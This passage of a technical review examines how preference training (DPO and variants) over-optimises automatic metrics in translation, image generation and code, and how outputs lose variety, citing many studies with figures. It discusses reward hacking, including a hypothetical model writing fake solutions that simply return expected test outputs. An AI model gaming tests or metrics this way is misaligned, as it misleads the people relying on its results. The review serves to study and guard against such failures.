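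The best combination matched the three-source data on xCOMET-QE out of English (92.87 against 92.75) and nearly matched it on CometKiwi and Metric-X, with chrF at 49.11. However, it was chosen by its xCOMET-QE score on the test sentences. Tuning a selection rule on the same metric that builds the pairs risks the mistake that Yang and colleagues' β test exposed. The choice seems to have been sound here, because the held-out learned metrics also improved a little and the gain out of English held on the following year's test set.

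### A gain that translators confirmed

Human references are not necessarily the best translations. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, point out that translators differ in skill and that translated text tends to keep some of the source language's grammar. Their method uses no references, and nearly everything they measured improved.

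The NVIDIA model has 500 million parameters and translates from English into 30 languages. Training ran for five rounds, each with 8,000 new English sentences. For each sentence, the candidates were 64 sampled translations and the model's default translation. The winner was the candidate with the highest CometKiwi score, and the loser was a random candidate that scored at least 0.005 lower. Each round ended with eight passes of DPO over these pairs, with β set to 0.5.

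The pairs covered only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Here are average scores on one of the two test sets before and after training:

| Metric | The 5 trained languages | The other 25 languages |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (chose the pairs) | 0.827 → 0.840 | 0.841 → 0.853 |
| COMET | 0.842 → 0.856 | 0.881 → 0.894 |
| BLEURT | 0.723 → 0.738 | 0.769 → 0.787 |
| BLEU | 34.5 → 35.3 | 34.1 → 35.3 |

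All the held-out metrics rose, and they rose about as much in languages that had no preference pairs. COMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so its rise is weak evidence, but BLEU works quite differently. Some of the improvements were specific to languages outside the training data. For instance, Latvian normally respells foreign names, and the model did this only occasionally before preference training but almost always afterwards. Uhlig and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned the convention and that preference training made it apply it.

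Professional translators then marked the errors in 100 sentences in each of two languages. They gave 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for an output that was not a translation at all. The average penalty per sentence fell from 6.26 to 5.22 in Japanese and from 6.40 to 5.03 in Lithuanian. Both changes were statistically significant.

However, neither Japanese nor Lithuanian was among the five training languages. Uhlig and colleagues chose them to test their main question, whether improvements carry over to other languages. Over-optimising CometKiwi would probably do the most harm in the five training languages, where CometKiwi had picked the winners, but no translator examined the output in those. Hindi, one of the five, was the only language whose BLEU fell, by 0.4 on both test sets. Its scores on the three learned metrics rose, so the drop is at most weak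 evidence of over-optimisation.

Five rounds of optimising against one fixed metric should amplify any fault the metric overrates. If CometKiwi always overrated translations with a fault that appeared in 2% of them, 73% of the winners would have had that fault in the first round alone. The results suggest that CometKiwi overrated no common fault in this model's outputs, or none that BLEU and the translators would penalise. A small model also makes many plain mistakes, so its outputs have many real differences in quality that a metric can detect.

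Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, also started from a model with obvious faults. GaMS-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model for Slovene, sometimes answered in the wrong language or stopped halfway through. The researchers translated English articles with it and with a second model, EuroLLM, and built about 35,000 pairs. They chose 55% of the pairs by CometKiwi score, keeping only those whose two scores differed by more than 0.05. The rest came from simple checks. In 22% of all pairs, one translation was in the wrong language, and in 3% one was cut short. In the last 20%, the loser was a copy of the winner with an unwanted label such as "Slovene translation:" in front.

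After DPO, language and formatting errors on new Wikipedia articles fell from 12% to 0.8%, and COMET rose by about 0.04. The error rate is more convincing, because it is easy to check whether a text is in Slovene, while COMET belongs to the same family as the metric used to choose the pairs. The pairs with an added label are also unusually clean because their two outputs differ only in the fault the developer wants to remove, so the model cannot learn an unrelated habit from them.

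### A claim of no reward hacking

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw no consistent sign of reward hacking when they applied best selection to general instructions, but their benchmark results are less reassuring.

They began with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the UltraFeedback pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, added the data set's own preferred answer, and used the Skywork reward model to pick the best of the 17 as the new winner. They repeated this in a second round with samples from the model trained in the first. β was 0.1.

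The second-round model beat a model trained on the original pairs in 58.6% of comparisons on new prompts. Skywork judged these comparisons too, by scoring eight answers from each model and comparing the best of each eight. The result shows that the model didn't merely memorise its training pairs, but over-optimising Skywork would also produce it. To check for that, Kim and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks:

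| Benchmark | DPO on the original pairs | After one round of new winners | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.5 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

The paper describes performance as largely stable and mentions only minor fluctuations in MMLU and GSM8K. It doesn't comment on IFEval, where the second round lost 7.6 points. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, and a drop of this size on its roughly 500 prompts is unlikely to be chance. All four scores were lower after two rounds than after DPO on the original pairs, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

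This still doesn't prove that the model exploited Skywork, and nobody rated the answers by hand. The second-round model had trained for longer than the baseline, and more training of any kind can weaken skills that the training data don't exercise. Kim and colleagues also trained a model for two rounds on the original pairs, which would have been the right comparison, but they report only its win rate. If that model had kept its IFEval score, the new winners would be the likely cause of the drop.

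Their theoretical argument for better winners also leaves open whether selecting them over-optimises the metric, because it assumes that the reward is exactly right. Under that assumption, taking the best of K samples can strengthen the training signal when the model is far from its target. The accompanying simulation scores each output by its distance from the correct answer, so the error e is zero and over-optimisation cannot occur.

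### Images chosen by a text reader

A metric that scores only part of an output can reward damage to the rest. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, tested this by training Stable Diffusion 3.5-M, a public image generator, on image pairs chosen by optical character recognition (OCR). The OCR metric checks only whether the lettering in an image is correct.

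This generator is a flow model. It starts from random noise and moves step by step towards an image, following directions it has learned. Such a model gives no convenient probability for a finished image, so FlowDPO, the version of DPO for these models, uses prediction errors instead. Let ℓ_w be the model's squared error in predicting the direction between noise and the winning image, and ℓ_l the same for the losing image. The loss is

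$$
\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta\big[(\ell_w-\ell_w^{\text{ref}})-(\ell_l-\ell_l^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big],
$$

where the superscript marks the reference model's errors. The loss goes down when the model predicts the winner better, but also when it predicts the loser worse, and nothing limits how much worse. Han and colleagues argue that this pushes the model out of the region of realistic images, which they call manifold drift.

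The first demonstration of drift away from realistic outputs is a toy problem where realistic points lie on a curved surface and the preferred ones lie on two bumps. With β = 1, FlowDPO put 92% of its samples in the preferred area, but none of them were on the surface. With β = 100, 88% were on the surface, but only 43% were in the preferred area. Fine-tuning on the winners alone put 94% in the preferred area and 88% on the surface. The definition of a preferred point is exact here, so a faulty metric can't explain the drift.

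The results for real images are similar. GenEval checks whether an image contains the objects requested in the prompt, while HPSv3 and UniReward are learned models of human preference. None of these three metrics was used to choose the preference pairs.

| Training | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
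| FlowDPO with a KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

Plain FlowDPO improved the lettering but lowered all three held-out scores. ThermoDPO-weighted, Han and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty when the model predicts the winner badly. It improved the lettering more than plain FlowDPO did and slightly raised all three held-out scores.

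The size of the harm depends on guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The table uses a guidance of 4.5. At 2.0, FlowDPO raised OCR from 0.36 to 0.93 and lowered GenEval from 0.53 to 0.49, but HPSv3 rose from 5.38 to 7.18 and UniReward from 2.78 to 2.97. These last two increases are not visible in the percentages that Han and colleagues publish, because they compare every result with the untrained model at 4.5.

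Some damage may also not show up in the held-out scores. With the KL penalty, FlowDPO had the best lettering in the table and nearly unchanged held-out scores, yet Han and colleagues saw a noticeable loss of quality in the images. Because they were judging competitors to their own method, they also asked people to compare images for 30 prompts. The raters generally preferred ThermoDPO-weighted for visual quality and found its lettering competitive with the other methods'. With 30 prompts and no ties, a method has to win at least 21 before the result is unlikely to be chance, so this comparison can detect only large differences.

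### Tests and answer keys

An OCR check, like a unit test, is accurate about what it tests but misses errors in anything else. How much this matters for code and reasoning depends on how hard the problems are.

Suppose a model can see the tests that its program must pass, and in 2% of its attempts it writes a fake solution that just returns the expected outputs. These fake solutions always pass. If genuine attempts pass half the time, fake solutions make up 4% of the passing candidates. If genuine attempts pass 10% of the time, the share is 17%, and at 1% it is 67%. A winner picked at random from the passing candidates has the same probability of being fake, while the loser is never fake because it comes from the candidates that failed.

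Larger pools make this worse indirectly. On the hardest problems in this example, only 14% of pools of five contain a passing program, so most of those problems yield no pair, whereas 78% of pools of 50 do. The extra pairs come mostly from problems where two in three winners are fake. A second, held-out set of tests would expose the fake winners.

The same logic applies to right answers reached by wrong reasoning. If a model solves 10% of problems properly and guesses the rest, it gets 32.5% right on multiple-choice questions with four options, and 69% of those right answers are guesses. On questions with a free numerical answer, where a guess might succeed 1% of the time, only 8% of its right answers are guesses. Pang and colleagues trained on problems with free numerical answers, which is some reassurance about their results. Even with multiple choice, sound reasoning appears only in the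 chosen responses, so the pairs still favour it, but most pairs contrast a lucky guess with an unlucky one.

### When harm appeared

The main cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | Candidates | Training | Held-out measures | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, low β | Model's own samples | DPO, β = 0.1 | COMET and BLEU fell | None |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, references in the pool | Model, GPT-4 and human | CPO, β = 0.1 | chrF and BLEU fell out of English, learned metrics rose | None |
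| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, one source | Model's own samples | CPO, β = 0.1 | chrF and BLEU fell slightly out of English, learned metrics rose | None |
| Uhlig and colleagues | Model's own samples | DPO, β = 0.5, five rounds | All rose on average | Fewer errors in two untrained languages |
| Kim and colleagues, second round | Winner mostly from the model, loser from the data set | DPO, β = 0.1 | Four benchmarks fell | None |
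| Han and colleagues, FlowDPO | Image pairs chosen by OCR | FlowDPO, β = 100 | All three fell at the higher guidance | Raters generally preferred the remedy |

Using a single source of candidates seems to help, but it isn't enough, since Yang and colleagues' model also learned from its own samples. A higher β helped within Yang and colleagues' experiments and in the toy problem with the curved surface. But β can't explain the differences between studies, because at β = 0.5 Yang and colleagues still lost two points of BLEU, while Uhlig and colleagues gained one. The two studies also differed in model, metric, selection rule and learning rate, and β has a different meaning in FlowDPO.

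The losing outputs seem to contribute to much of the fall in held-out scores. In both the translation study and the image study, fine-tuning only on winners chosen by learned metrics or OCR raised the chosen metric and lowered the held-out averages very little, if at all. The gain in the chosen metric was usually smaller than from training on pairs. A developer who sees held-out scores falling could therefore try fine-tuning on the winners alone before replacing the metric.

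There is little human evidence for or against over-optimisation. Translators confirmed Uhlig and colleagues' gains, and raters confirmed the gains in Liu and colleagues' summaries. None of the cases in the table includes human ratings that show a trained model doing worse than before training, so the evidence of harm comes from other metrics, benchmarks and what researchers noticed in the outputs. Repetitive translations and a lower score for following exact instructions are hard to dismiss, but a two-point fall in chrF could reflect only a change of wording.

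## Loss of variety in the trained model's outputs

Most quality metrics score one output at a time, so a model that gives every user the same excellent story can score very well. Training on pairs pushes a model towards this kind of repetition, because a good output that narrowly misses the top score is never chosen as the preferred output and may be used as the rejected one.

### Why one good output crowds out the others

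The exact solution to DPO's objective is π* ∝ π_ref·exp(R/β), where R is an output's reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. For any two outputs a and b, then,

$$
\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.
$$

As β falls, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. Suppose a model asked to name a seaside café is equally likely to suggest Low Tide, The Lighthouse or Salt. The metric scores them 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, which few customers would consider a real difference.

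| β | Low Tide | The Lighthouse | Salt | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from the entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely outputs that would have the same entropy.

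The formula assumes that training uses the scores themselves, which makes β = 0.1 look safe. In the pairs, Low Tide always beats the other two names, and DPO treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.4. If training on these pairs at β = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, Low Tide becomes about 22,000 times as likely as each of the others and has 99.99% of the probability. Extreme selection would use only the pair of Low Tide and Salt. If each name had its own logit, The Lighthouse would still drop to 0.7%, although no pair marked it as worse.

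A real model is rarely trained on one prompt often enough for this to happen. It learns across prompts, so it picks up whatever the top-scoring outputs tend to share, such as a tone or a way of opening a story. A median split, which draws winners from the whole upper half of the pool, should narrow the model's outputs less because several good outputs can win.

When outputs have exactly the same reward, the formula leaves them in their original proportions, whatever the value of β. But as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), if reward were the only objective, putting all the probability on one of the tied outputs would be just as good as sharing it among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested pass/fail rewards on very simple models that choose each token from the previous one alone. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs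 were valid, but their entropy had fallen almost to zero. These models could not reproduce the formula's distribution exactly, but they could have represented a much broader distribution than the one training produced.

### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

Some narrowing is intended, since a model that stops giving wrong answers has less varied outputs. Narrowing is unwanted when it removes good alternatives, but most measures of variety do not distinguish this from the loss of wrong answers.

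| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words or attributes | How many different words, names or other items appear | The same idea in new words |
| Embedding distance | How far apart the outputs are in meaning, on average | Whether the differences are mistakes |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability | Whether the alternatives are any good |
| Pass@k | How often at least one of k attempts succeeds | Whether there are several ways of succeeding |

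*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on models that learn from their own outputs, argues against using entropy as a proxy for useful variety and recommends reporting pass@k as well as average success.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the two kinds of narrowing by measuring embedding distance among all 16 outputs for a prompt and among only the correct ones. If the distance falls among all outputs but not among the correct ones, the lost variety was mostly errors. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

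The share of the loss in variety that remained among correct outputs depended on the task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% for the exact instructions in IFEval. Even the remaining loss may be harmless in mathematics, because the comparison excluded the models' reasoning, and two correct final answers can look alike even if the model reached them by different methods.

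The loss of variety was clearer in creative writing. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and after full training this fell to about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Training therefore helps a reader who wants one story but gives much less choice to someone who asks for 16. Counting distinct word sequences would have been misleading here, because for one of the trained models that measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

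How much variety DPO removed depended on the training before it. In the Think models, which learn to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO removed only another 4%. In the Instruct models, which answer directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think models' variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model with little variety left produces winners and losers that are nearly the same, so the pairs have little effect. Many of these pairs came from the delta learning recipe, so the figures do not isolate the effect of selecting by score.

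### Diverse Preference Optimization

Lanchantin and colleagues changed the selection rule to reward variety directly. Their method, DivPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss but builds each pair as follows:

1. Sample N candidates and score each one.
2. Form a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, using a threshold ρ. This is a percentage of the range between the pool's top and bottom scores. The high group contains every candidate within that distance of the top, and the low group every candidate within that distance of the bottom.
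3. Make the most unusual candidate in the high group the winner.
4. Make the most common candidate in the low group the loser.

At ρ = 0 this is extreme selection, and at ρ = 50% every candidate is in one of the two groups. The five scores used earlier (0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.39) have a range of 0.42, so at ρ = 30% the high group includes scores down to 0.684 and has three members. Without the lowest score, the range would be only 0.15 and the high group would contain just the top candidate. One very bad output can therefore lower the score needed to enter the high group. In a pool of 100 with normally distributed scores, the high group has about two members at ρ = 10% and about 16 at ρ = 30%.

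They tried three ways of deciding which outputs are unusual:

- **Model probability.** The less likely the model is to write an output, the more unusual it is.
- **Word frequency.** An output is unusual if its words are rare in the rest of its group.
- **A judge model.** Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct reads the group and picks the most or least unusual output.

#### Personas

The first experiment used a single prompt, which asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a strict data format. An output scored 1 if the format was valid and 0 if not. More than 10% of the people the untrained model generated were named Astrid.

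Since all valid outputs had the same score, DivPO chose both the winner and the loser from among them. Lanchantin and colleagues added some pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep the format correct. The DPO baseline used only valid–invalid pairs. In the online versions, the model generated new candidates at every training step. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 personas from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs.

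| Training | Distinct attributes, average | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO by word frequency, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO by word frequency, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The abstract's figure of 45.6% more diverse attributes is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods. DivPO's figure is more than six times the other method's.

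DPO narrowed the outputs in both ways here. It nearly eliminated invalid outputs, as intended, but online DPO also reduced the variety of names, cities and occupations, even though no pair was chosen to favour one name over another. The small drop with fixed pairs is less certain, because the share of distinct values tends to fall as a sample grows, and the untrained model had fewer than half as many valid outputs as the others. Sample size does not explain the drop with online DPO, which produced fewer distinct values than the untrained model from more than twice as many valid outputs.

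DivPO's best result also has an advantage, because it came from selecting pairs by how rare their attributes were, which is close to what the test measures. Selecting by model probability is less closely tied to the test, but it still reached 46.3% with online training.

#### Stories

For the second experiment, the model listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 lists for each of 5,000 titles, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model and trained on fixed pairs. They tested on 1,000 new titles, with 16 lists per title, so the highest possible number of distinct words was 80. These are the results when model probability decided which lists were unusual:

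| Training | Distinct words | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO, highest and lowest scores | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The DivPO abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity at similar win rates. That figure is the increase from 31.1 to 54.3 words at ρ = 30%, where DivPO's win rate was 16 points lower than DPO's. At ρ = 10% the win rates are similar, but diversity increases by only 10%. Even that increase could be due to chance, because the DivPO model at ρ = 1% differs from the DPO model by five words, although their preference pairs should be almost the same.

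At ρ = 50%, the trained model loses to the untrained one more often than it wins. Raising ρ therefore increases variety but lowers quality as measured by the reward model. Still, at any given ArmoRM score, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as those from DPO with a different β or from the untrained model at other sampling temperatures. The three ways of identifying unusual outputs gave broadly similar trade-offs.

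The gain was smaller for stories than for word lists. Lanchantin and colleagues had the untrained Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list. At ρ = 30%, sets of 16 stories had 15% more distinct words than sets written from DPO's lists, and their average ArmoRM score was about 2% lower.

The story experiment used ArmoRM both to select the preference pairs and to evaluate the results, and no human rated the lists or the stories. This matters more for DivPO than for most selection rules because DivPO selects for unusual outputs, which a learned metric is most likely to score wrongly.

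### Soft Preference Learning

Changing the training objective is another way to preserve variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the KL divergence has two parts:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi).
$$

H(π) is the trained model's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the trained model writes text that the reference model considers unlikely. In DPO, β controls both parts, so a developer who raises it to keep more variety also pulls the model back towards its untrained behaviour. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and leaves β on the cross-entropy. The loss becomes

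$$
\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],
$$

which is ordinary DPO when α = β. The exact solution is the DPO solution raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Raising α therefore flattens the distribution over whole outputs. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, and over a long text this lets in many unlikely tokens. In their example stories, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code and non-words.

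The theory concerns disagreement between people. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO model makes the majority's answer about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely as the other. With α = 0.2 the ratio is about 1,000, and with α = 1 it is 4, which matches the raters' 80:20 split.

If a metric labels a pair the same way every time, the ideal solution gives the loser no share, whatever the value of α. In practice, raising α still reduces how far the model has to move to reach a given loss, but the effect can be small. In the café example, raising α to 0.2 would only cut Low Tide's share at a loss of 0.31 from 99.99% to 98.7%.

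Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the loss and that the penalty only opposes it. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. The two accounts are compatible, because maximising reward concentrates the distribution, while the entropy inside the KL term resists this only weakly when β is small.

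On chat prompts, Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO under various sampling settings, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between quality and variety than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and beat every sampling method in six.

They also tested whether variety helps a model solve mathematical problems in repeated attempts. The 7-billion-parameter models learned from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge, and then made up to 128 attempts at each problem. The table gives the share of GSM8K school problems solved in at least one attempt, with α/β = 1.1 for Soft Preference Learning:

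| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

Extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. In a single attempt at an easy problem, it lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. Sampling at a slightly higher temperature, with no change to training, gave about half of the gain over DPO on hard problems. With min-p sampling, which removes tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard school problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on harder competition problems. The test drew 200 problems from each data set and split them by difficulty, so a few points' difference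 on the hard ones may come from a handful of problems.

### Success in one attempt and in many

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average success rate across the two problems is 35% with one attempt and 91% with 16. If training changes the two rates to 95% and 1%, the average rises to 48% with one attempt but falls to 57% with 16.

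In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran repeated rounds of DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics rose from 61.8% to 71.0%. Improvement generally levelled off after four or five rounds. As accuracy rose, both correct and incorrect solutions became less varied in their words, meaning and equations, so the model lost good alternatives too. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone also reduced variety, by one measure slightly more than DPO did.

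They also gave the starting model up to 64 attempts at each problem that the later models newly solved. It solved nearly all of them, which suggests that training mostly made the model choose answers it could already find. This evidence is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where 64 guesses would usually include the right option. It also does not show that success over many attempts fell, because the later models did not get the same 64 attempts. The voting experiments by Prasad and colleagues also suggest that training mostly helped the model choose among answers it could already find, since their second round improved single answers but not the eight-way vote.

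*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured many attempts over repeated rounds of self-improvement. Progress stopped after about four rounds, and variety, measured by pass@k, fell. *DIVE* (2025) still described the loss of variety in such loops as underexplored. Lanchantin and colleagues report that its remedy is to reuse outputs from earlier rounds.

The clearest recent figures come from methods that don't train on preference pairs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports an experiment in which the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from its own outputs. Its single-attempt success rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its success within 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained a Llama model to write database queries with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares outputs for the same prompt. On one of two data sets, success within eight attempts gradually declined.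 Two variants that replaced the usual KL penalty with a different divergence stayed above the starting level. A similar loss under repeated DPO is therefore plausible, but these experiments didn't measure it.

Other evidence suggests that the loss is avoidable. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that one DPO step barely changed a small model's single-attempt success on mathematics but clearly raised its success within ten attempts. This was only the first round, so variety could still decline in later ones. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the Think model lost variety but could still find answers. Full training raised its single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 93%, and every model solved 94–97% of the problems within 16 attempts.

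*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It attributes the decline in success over many attempts to continued training on problems the model already solves. It also reports that the model gains new abilities, which the average over all problems can hide. Directing training away from solved problems improved success within k attempts for a wide range of k.

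If the same explanation holds for DPO, the type of metric matters. With a pass/fail check, problems the model has already mastered mostly drop out of the data. A reward model almost always scores one candidate highest, even when all are good, so training keeps reducing the variety of the model's outputs on prompts where there is little left to improve.

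## Checks and limits that reduce over-optimisation

A developer can guard against over-optimisation before building the pairs, while choosing them, during training and afterwards. The easiest check is to read some of the preferred outputs before training.

### Reading the winners

Suppose again that 2% of a model's outputs cite an invented source and that the metric always ranks these outputs highest. With five candidates per prompt, about 10% of winners have the fault. Someone who reads 30 winners has a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 45% for someone who reads 30 random outputs. With 50 candidates per prompt, reading just five winners gives a 99% chance of seeing it.

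The reader also has to recognise the fault, and a quick skim would miss an invented source because it looks real until somebody looks it up. Some losers are worth reading too, because they may include correct answers that a checker failed to parse. The case for auditing is based on this arithmetic, not on an experiment comparing models trained on audited and unaudited pairs. But an audit takes only an hour or two, and if a program can detect the fault, the developer can remove every output that has it.

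### Combining several metrics

A second metric may catch errors that a reader would miss, provided it doesn't make the same ones. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this on translation in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used one metric at a time to pick the best. For metrics that need references, they used the other samples, as in MBR scoring. The remaining metrics compared each translation with the source. The baseline was the model's default translation.

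Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 source texts for each of six language pairs. They gave each translation a penalty from 0 to 25, and the same rater judged all translations of a given text. The automatic scores below are averages over 14 language pairs. The human penalties are averages over the seven types of text that the raters saw in English–German and Chinese–English, with each type counted equally.

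| Metric that picked the translation | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF | Human penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default translation) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 2.58 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 | 2.96 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 | 2.84 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 50.4 | 3.09 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 3.21 |
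| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 55.3 | 2.54 |

The translations selected with each metric scored best on that metric. They also scored well on related metrics, so all five sets scored above the default translations on MetricX and XCOMET-XXL. Human raters found more serious errors in four of the five sets than in the default translations. Most differences within a single type of text were too small to be significant. Across the six language pairs, however, no single metric generally improved on the default, and several made the translations significantly worse in one language.

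In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says that the seller has not sent it yet but can send it in the afternoon. Selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a fluent translation that says instead that the item is out of stock. XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect score, but the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored it below the default translation.

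Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing translations by a single metric tended to improve fluency in widely spoken languages but reduced accuracy in most language pairs. They suggest that people preferred MBR translations in earlier studies because those studies used weaker models, whose fluency had more room to improve. If so, those studies are weaker evidence for training a strong model on MBR rankings, which Yang and colleagues did with an older model.

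Combining metrics worked better. The most successful method ranked all 128 candidates by each metric and picked the one with the best average rank. It used both learned metrics and ones that count overlapping words or characters. Across the six language pairs, raters gave its picks significantly lower penalties than the default translations, and on the two pairs in the table its average penalty was 2.35. Combining two closely related metrics did not help. When MetricX-QE chose the top 32 candidates and MetricX picked from those, the average penalty was 2.63.

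Averaging ranks also limits the damage from one very wrong score. If one metric ranks a candidate first out of 128 and three others put it in the middle, its average rank is about 48, however large the first metric's error was. However, this method requires several metrics to score every candidate, and it doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, try to clean up a single metric instead. MBR scoring fills a table, M, with a row for each candidate and a column for each sample that serves as a reference, and then averages each row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern multiplies a column of candidate weights, u_i, by a row of reference weights, v_i, and has a size, s_i. The method keeps only the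 k largest patterns,

$$
\hat M=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},
$$

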